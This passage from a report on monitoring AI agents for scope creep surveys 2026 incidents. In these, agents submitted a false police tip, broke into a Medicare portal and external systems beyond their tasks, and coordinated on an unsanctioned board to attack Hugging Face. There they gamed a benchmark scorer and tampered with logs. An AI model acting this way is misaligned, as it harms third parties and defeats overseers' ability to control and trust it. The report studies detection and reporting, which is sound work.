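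Reviewers also get tired. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and at one point showed each of them a clearly dangerous command for approval. Only 13.6% refused it, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Approving commands in the middle of other work is also harder than reading a sample of logs as a separate task. Still, the drop over a session suggests that organisations should keep reviews short and occasionally plant a known breach to see whether reviewers notice it.

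### Re-approval

At a periodic review, the system's owner and the risk staff compare the register entry with how people now use the system, then renew, change or end the approval. The companion guide recommends doing this at least once a year, using interviews as well as logs. It suggests asking users whether they have used the system for something they weren't sure was allowed, and whether they know of colleagues who have. At the help desk, an interview might reveal that a manager had based bonuses on a ranking, something the agent's logs could not show.

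The review should lead to a decision about each new use it finds. Under the guide's approach, the organisation puts acceptable uses through its normal approval process and investigates the others. It can also approve an urgent new use temporarily, with an expiry date that only a formal renewal can extend.

Yearly reviews detect scope creep late, because a new use that starts on a random date waits six months on average before anyone examines it. They also achieve little if the owner just confirms last year's description from memory. An organisation could guard against this by cutting off the agent's access on the renewal date unless the owner has submitted a sample of recent tasks, though the cutoff would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

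### The privacy objection

Staff can reasonably object to an employer reading everything they type into an assistant. Counts and colleagues estimate that about 10% of Copilot Chat use is personal. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a doctor or an application for another job reveals things their employer has no good reason to know.

Removing names from logs may not be enough to protect people's privacy. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes prompts that get a language model to predict people's demographic traits from their ChatGPT conversations. Monitoring can also creep in scope. A manager could use a log of everyone's requests to evaluate staff, because it shows who needs a lot of help and with what.

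The usual reply is that an organisation can study how people use AI without anyone reading individual conversations. Clio's models leave private details out of their summaries, and its software discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final groups. Microsoft's researchers also worked in a system where nobody could view the conversations, and reported only figures covering at least five users from five customers.

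This works well for finding common uses. It doesn't help much with rare ones, because one manager's ranking would fall below any such minimum and be left out of the results. The same protections also make errors harder to find. In its study of agents' tool calls, for example, Anthropic could not manually inspect the underlying data to check its model's classifications.

For serious breaches, a better reply is that monitoring also protects people other than the user. The technicians have a strong interest in someone noticing that their manager ranks them with an untested system. The manager's privacy seems a weak reason to prevent such monitoring, since the request was about work and went through the company's software. An employer could fairly use a classifier to check every request for a few kinds of serious breaches if it told staff in advance, kept flagged tasks away from their line managers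 and promptly deleted everything else.

Even then, reviewers in the worked example would read 1,990 permitted tasks to find 475 forbidden ones. Each false alarm exposes someone who did nothing wrong, so an employer with an inaccurate classifier has a weaker case for monitoring. The case is weaker still if limiting the data, for example by removing the technicians' names from the tickets, would work just as well.

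### Approvals that nobody can test

All of these methods fail if the approval is too vague to compare with what the agent does. If the register entry reads "analysing help-desk tickets", which arguably allows the ranking, there are no grounds for flagging it, even if a classifier or human reviewer correctly identifies it as staff evaluation. The tool-call baseline may not help either, since nobody could say whether the work during the baseline period was in scope.

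Vague permission caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its classifier. The classifier generally identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. It is hard to tell from those words how much the user had authorised.

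Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested what a reviewing model needs to know by placing the same operation, such as a refund, in contexts where a written policy allowed it and others where the policy forbade it. A filter that looks only for harmful content let through 72 of 80 forbidden requests, because operations like refunds aren't harmful in themselves. Two of the eight systems judged all 160 requests correctly from the policy and the evidence of permission. Others made mistakes with the same information, so a clear rule makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it.

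For the help-desk agent, a testable entry might say:

- The agent produces a weekly summary of faults by type, number and repair time.
- The summary does not name, score or compare technicians.
- Nobody uses it for decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal.

Software can check the ban on names by searching each answer for anyone in the staff directory, and a second model can look for scores and comparisons. A person can review anything the agent produces other than the weekly summary, because the department won't think of every use to forbid. Reviewing these outputs is manageable for an agent with one regular job, but a general assistant would send reviewers something new every few minutes.

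The agent's logs can't show whether anyone has broken the rule about pay, promotion and dismissal. To find out, the department would have to ask the manager how they decided on the bonuses.

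## What the incidents of 2026 show about detection

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than twenty cases in which their agents did things nobody had asked for. OpenAI alone had published 19 by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Both companies keep detailed records of their agents' work and employ people who study misbehaviour, so they should be better able than most organisations to notice when an agent exceeds its task.

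### A false tip to the police

On 18 July Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

One of the pages belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude filled in the form as a possible witness who remembered seeing someone near the scene. It left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam label probably prevented some wasted work, but it didn't alert anyone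 that an AI had written the tip.

The police first heard of the incident when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, though by the published dates the delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months. Anthropic had been concentrating its reviews on cybersecurity tests, and it probably found the tip when it later extended them to other tasks with internet access.

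Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of unintended action. Claude ran commands on outside servers, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given.

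Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It moved some tests offline, changed its training, and built software to detect and block such actions. In Anthropic's tests, the software blocked every case in the report. That is a good sign, but Anthropic built the software with these kinds of behaviour in mind, so the tests can't show how well it would work on new kinds.

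### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards that its public models usually have, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

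Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It shows where the time went:

| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
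| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Taking 54 days is not especially slow for that many records, but a search after the fact could not stop the agent. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the breach. It then emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, where the agency's security staff found the message almost 36 hours later.

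Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that officials were furious about the delay. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Hollingworth (2026) adds in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

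### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed another attack much sooner. It had given agents in separate, isolated environments a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced the break-in a little over a week after 13 July. It is less clear who first raised the alarm.

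Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They found that the agents took no more than four hours to develop a way to cheat on the whole benchmark, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

Early accounts of the agents' motive differed, even though the agents' messages could be read. In July, The Decoder, drawing on OpenAI's account, described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's August report, gives the motive as understanding how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would not stop an agent that mainly wants to study the scorer.

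The logs were also unreliable. Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Classifiers and human reviewers depend on records like these, so an organisation should keep a copy that its agents can't change.

After the attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. In September OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework for disclosing misbehaviour. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

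### Security tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

In these tests, Anthropic allowed Claude to attack a practice network and said it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the open internet.

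The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering records for METR. The search missed them partly because the company did not have a complete list of the tests that could reach the internet.

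Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Few organisations could afford a search on this scale, and even Anthropic used Claude, the model under investigation, for most of the reading.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors models during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works as described, it could cut the delay in detecting these behaviours from months to minutes.

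The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

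### Who noticed, and how late

| Case | How it came to light | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Anthropic, probably in a wider review of old runs | 81 days until the police knew |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Up to 54 days to discovery, 83 until OpenAI's email |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it; first observer unclear | About two weeks from 7 July to the announcement |
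| Claude's January break-in | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About seven months to discovery |
| UK tests of Claude | AISI, which ran the tests | Unclear; public on 4 August |

In Philadelphia and Australia, the affected organisations did not identify the problem until the developer wrote to them. A strange form submission or web request looks like the nuisance traffic that every public website gets. Only the developer had the record that connected the activity to an agent and its task.

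The developers had those records from the start, but often searched them only after something else had gone wrong. OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's first search, and METR's investigation led indirectly to the discovery of the January case. Forlini reports that two of the four cases OpenAI published on 16 October were "critical", yet the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. So the delay depended heavily on when someone decided to search the records, and better classifiers will not help much if nobody runs them on the relevant ones.

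### Whether a use list would have caught them

None of these agents was working from an official register entry, so we have invented a plausible one for each task and ask whether it would have excluded what the agent did.

| Plausible entry | Would it exclude the act? | What could have enforced a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out example tasks on web pages | No, because filling in a form is a typical web task | Offline copies of the pages, or no permission to submit forms |
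| Researching medical spending | Not clearly, because the data were about medical spending | Access only to a fixed set of published sources |
| Solving a security benchmark | Only if the entry limited the agent to the test environment | Isolation that holds |
| Attacking a simulated network | Yes, because the targets were real | No connection to the internet |

The last entry excludes real targets, but Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated. Anthropic says its models never gave up on solving the exercises they were given, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. When researchers altered one record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. So a clearer statement of scope would not have been enough in that case, but disconnecting the test from the internet would have been.

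The police tip is a better argument for clear wording. Anthropic had written a list of forbidden actions, and submitting a harmless-looking form was not on it. An allowlist that permitted only reading pages would have excluded the tip, even if nobody had thought of police websites. A Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says Anthropic thinks stating targets, permitted actions and network boundaries more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. The summary also notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company relies on several layers of defence.

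*OpenAI flags new incidents of ‘concerning’ behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes a September case from OpenAI that is closer to office work. An agent worked out the answer to a question with code but had no web page to cite, so it created one by putting a file online without first getting the user's permission. An approved-use entry for "answering research questions" would not mention uploads, and a reviewer who saw only the finished answer might have counted the citation in its favor. If the agent had needed approval to publish files, the user would have known about the upload before it happened.

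Checking purposes against a register of approved uses would have missed most of these cases. Defenders of use lists could fairly reply that the break-ins were security failures, which a register was never meant to prevent.

### What the published cases leave out

Most of the cases come from the developers' own tests and internal work. All six that OpenAI published in September came from training or evaluation. Some of the agents had weaker safeguards than customers get, and those in the security tests had instructions to attack something. Anthropic considers its models' behaviour in those tests unlikely to arise in ordinary use. That is plausible for the break-ins but less reassuring about the October cases, which involved everyday tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms. Claude wrongly submitted forms in two evaluations and during internal use.

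The number of cases does not indicate how often agents overstep. Anthropic has Claude complete each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so even a rare action is likely to appear. An office that gives an agent the same task once a week might not see such an action for years. But that office probably keeps poorer records than Anthropic and would be less likely to notice one.

The developers also chose what to publish. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and OpenAI defined the week that METR treated as the Hugging Face incident. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the opening of METR's report, says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where they noted it. The investigators' statement is better evidence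 than the company's word, but it covers one incident at one company. METR had earlier documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

These cases exclude any incident that nobody detected. The seven-month delay in the January incident is therefore only the longest known, and the true maximum could be much longer. Scope creep of the kind the help-desk manager caused could also have gone undetected. None of these cases involves an employee who gave an agent a new purpose, but the developers were mostly searching for agents that misbehaved, and an agent that obediently ranked eight technicians would not count as misaligned.

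### What reporting duties will add

Several governments now require companies to report some incidents. After Anthropic's October report, the White House told AI companies to notify it of security incidents and correct them. Officials told Axios that the process is "not optional", according to Slashdot.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report incidents and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

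These deadlines apply only after a company knows about an incident. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour limit could have eliminated most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that. A company that searches its records less often would also have fewer incidents to report.

Many of the 2026 cases would probably not meet California's definition anyway. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain thefts of a model that lead to injury. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attempts to tamper with logs in the Hugging Face attack might fit that last category, but the false tip almost certainly would not. The law also requires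 reports to go to the state's emergency services office, not to the affected organisation, so it would not have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police.

The EU AI Act sets two separate duties to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of an incident. For Annex III uses, this second duty will apply in practice from 2 December 2027, when the other high-risk duties begin.

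Unlike California's, the EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a staff ranking that discriminated against older technicians could count even if nobody was physically hurt. But the reporting duty for high-risk systems would apply only if the help-desk agent had become one, and the provider's 15 days to report would begin only after it learned about the ranking.
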